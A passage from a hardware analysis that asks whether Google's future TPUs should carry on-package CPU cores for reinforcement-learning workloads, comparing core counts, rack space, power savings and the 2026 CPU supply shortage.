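The integrated design would have a third fewer cores. This assumes the 72 cores of Google's cloud instances, because Google hasn't published the number of cores in the TPU 8i's hosts. Google Cloud's *Google Axion processors* page lists up to 72 vCPUs for the C4A instances. Wong and Patel give 72 cores for C4A, so each vCPU is a full core. They counted 81 cores in photographs of the chip and think nine are spares that allow for manufacturing defects.

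Google has other Axion chips, however. The cheaper N4A instances have up to 64 cores, and Wong and Patel list 96 for C4A metal, a version that gives one customer direct access to the whole machine. Halperin (2025) announced it in *Announcing Axion C4A metal*, and it became generally available in May 2026. Google may also use a separate design for TPU hosts. The table shows how much the assumption matters:

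| Design | Cores per TPU | Cores for 1,024 TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One 64-core Axion per two TPUs | 32 | 32,768 |
| One 72-core Axion per two TPUs | 36 | 36,864 |
| One 96-core Axion per two TPUs | 48 | 49,152 |
| 24 cores in each package | 24 | 24,576 |
| 36 cores in each package | 36 | 36,864 |

Separate hosts with any of the three Axion chips have more cores than the MI300A-style design. But the MI300A dates from 2023, and three of AMD's newer 12-core chiplets would provide 36 cores per package, as many as each TPU gets when two share a 72-core Axion.

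The MI300A packages come out ahead if we count threads instead of cores. Each MI300A core runs two threads, so 1,024 packages would have 49,152 threads, compared with 36,864 for the 72-core Axions. But two threads on one core share its circuits, so they do much less work than two separate cores. The cores also differ in speed, and it isn't known which type the reported chip would use.

Google could easily make up the difference in CPU capacity for RL by adding a separate rack or two, without changing the TPU. One Vera rack has 22,528 cores, almost as many as Google would gain by putting 24 in each of 1,024 TPUs. A full Helion rack of 256-core processors has 36,864, the same as the total for the 72-core Axions.

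### What on-package cores could still add

Many of these drawbacks are smaller if the on-package cores supplement separate servers instead of replacing them. The on-package cores could schedule text generation, convert text into tokens and run small simulators, while separate servers run coding sandboxes. Google could then adjust the number of servers for each job and keep untrusted code away from the TPU. Nvidia already sells Vera both as a host for GPUs and as a separate CPU for sandboxes, so the two approaches can coexist.

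However, dividing the work this way would make RL a weaker explanation for putting CPU cores in the package, because scheduling and token conversion are just as necessary when a finished model serves users. If the sandboxes stayed on other servers, the on-package cores would mainly replace the TPU's host, and RL would be only one of several reasons to have them.

Replacing the host processors with cores in the TPU package could save board space. A group of 1,024 TPU 8i chips needs 512 Axion processors, each with its own socket, power supply and memory. The change would remove the sockets, but any memory outside the package would still take up room. The TPU would also need another way to reach the network and storage, such as the direct transfers that the TPU 8t already supports.

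Google evidently values rack space. Google Cloud says TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint and has double the computing power and HBM bandwidth of the 8i.

Putting CPU cores in the package might also save power, which Vahdat calls a "binding constraint" in today's data centers, alongside the supply of chips. But replacing a fully loaded PCIe link with short wires would save only about 6 watts per TPU, or 6 kilowatts for 1,024 of them. By comparison, the CPUs in one Vera rack use 64 to 115 kilowatts. Removing the host's separate power supply and other parts would save more, but the CPU cores would still need power in either location.

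### Would integration ease the CPU shortage?

Wong and Patel wrote in February 2026 that leading AI labs were running out of CPUs for RL and competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. Intel had unexpectedly used up its inventory, planned to raise prices and was moving production from PC chips to server chips.

Demand was still growing in November. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company's server sales to cloud providers and to other businesses had both more than doubled in a year, according to Kovar. She named AI agents as a major reason. AMD was working with its suppliers to secure enough wafers, packaging materials, advanced packaging and memory.

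A TPU with its own CPU cores would help customers in one respect, because they would get the cores with the TPU and wouldn't have to find as many separate servers. Google could reserve the supply years in advance. The shortage would remain, but Google, rather than its customers, would have to deal with it.

Putting CPU chiplets in the TPU package wouldn't produce more cores from the same silicon. If Google put three of AMD's 12-core chiplets in each of 1,024 TPUs, it would need 3,072 chiplets. AMD could use the same chiplets to make 384 of its 96-core server processors, which have eight each. Both options provide 36,864 cores. Integration would save some other parts, such as the server processors' own input/output chiplets and their circuit boards.

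Integration could make supply tighter. Both designs need advanced silicon, but an integrated TPU would also need more room in a complex package, and AMD is trying to secure advanced packaging. If the sandboxes used HBM instead of ordinary memory, they would take up a more expensive component. A fault in the CPU part could also make the whole TPU package unusable, unless Google included spare cores.

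Google has more choice of suppliers with separate CPU servers. It can buy x86 processors from AMD or Intel, use its own Axion chips, or combine all three. Intel makes its Xeon processors in its own factories, so they don't compete with AMD's chiplets for production at TSMC. CPU cores inside a TPU package would tie Google to one CPU design for as long as it made that TPU.

The reported chip would also come too late for the 2026 shortage. It belongs to the tenth generation, and most of the eighth was still listed as "coming soon" in November. Better use of existing servers could help sooner. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes use only a small part of the CPU capacity they request, so labs that still reserve whole cores for each sandbox may be able to run many more sandboxes on the CPUs they have, if they have enough memory.
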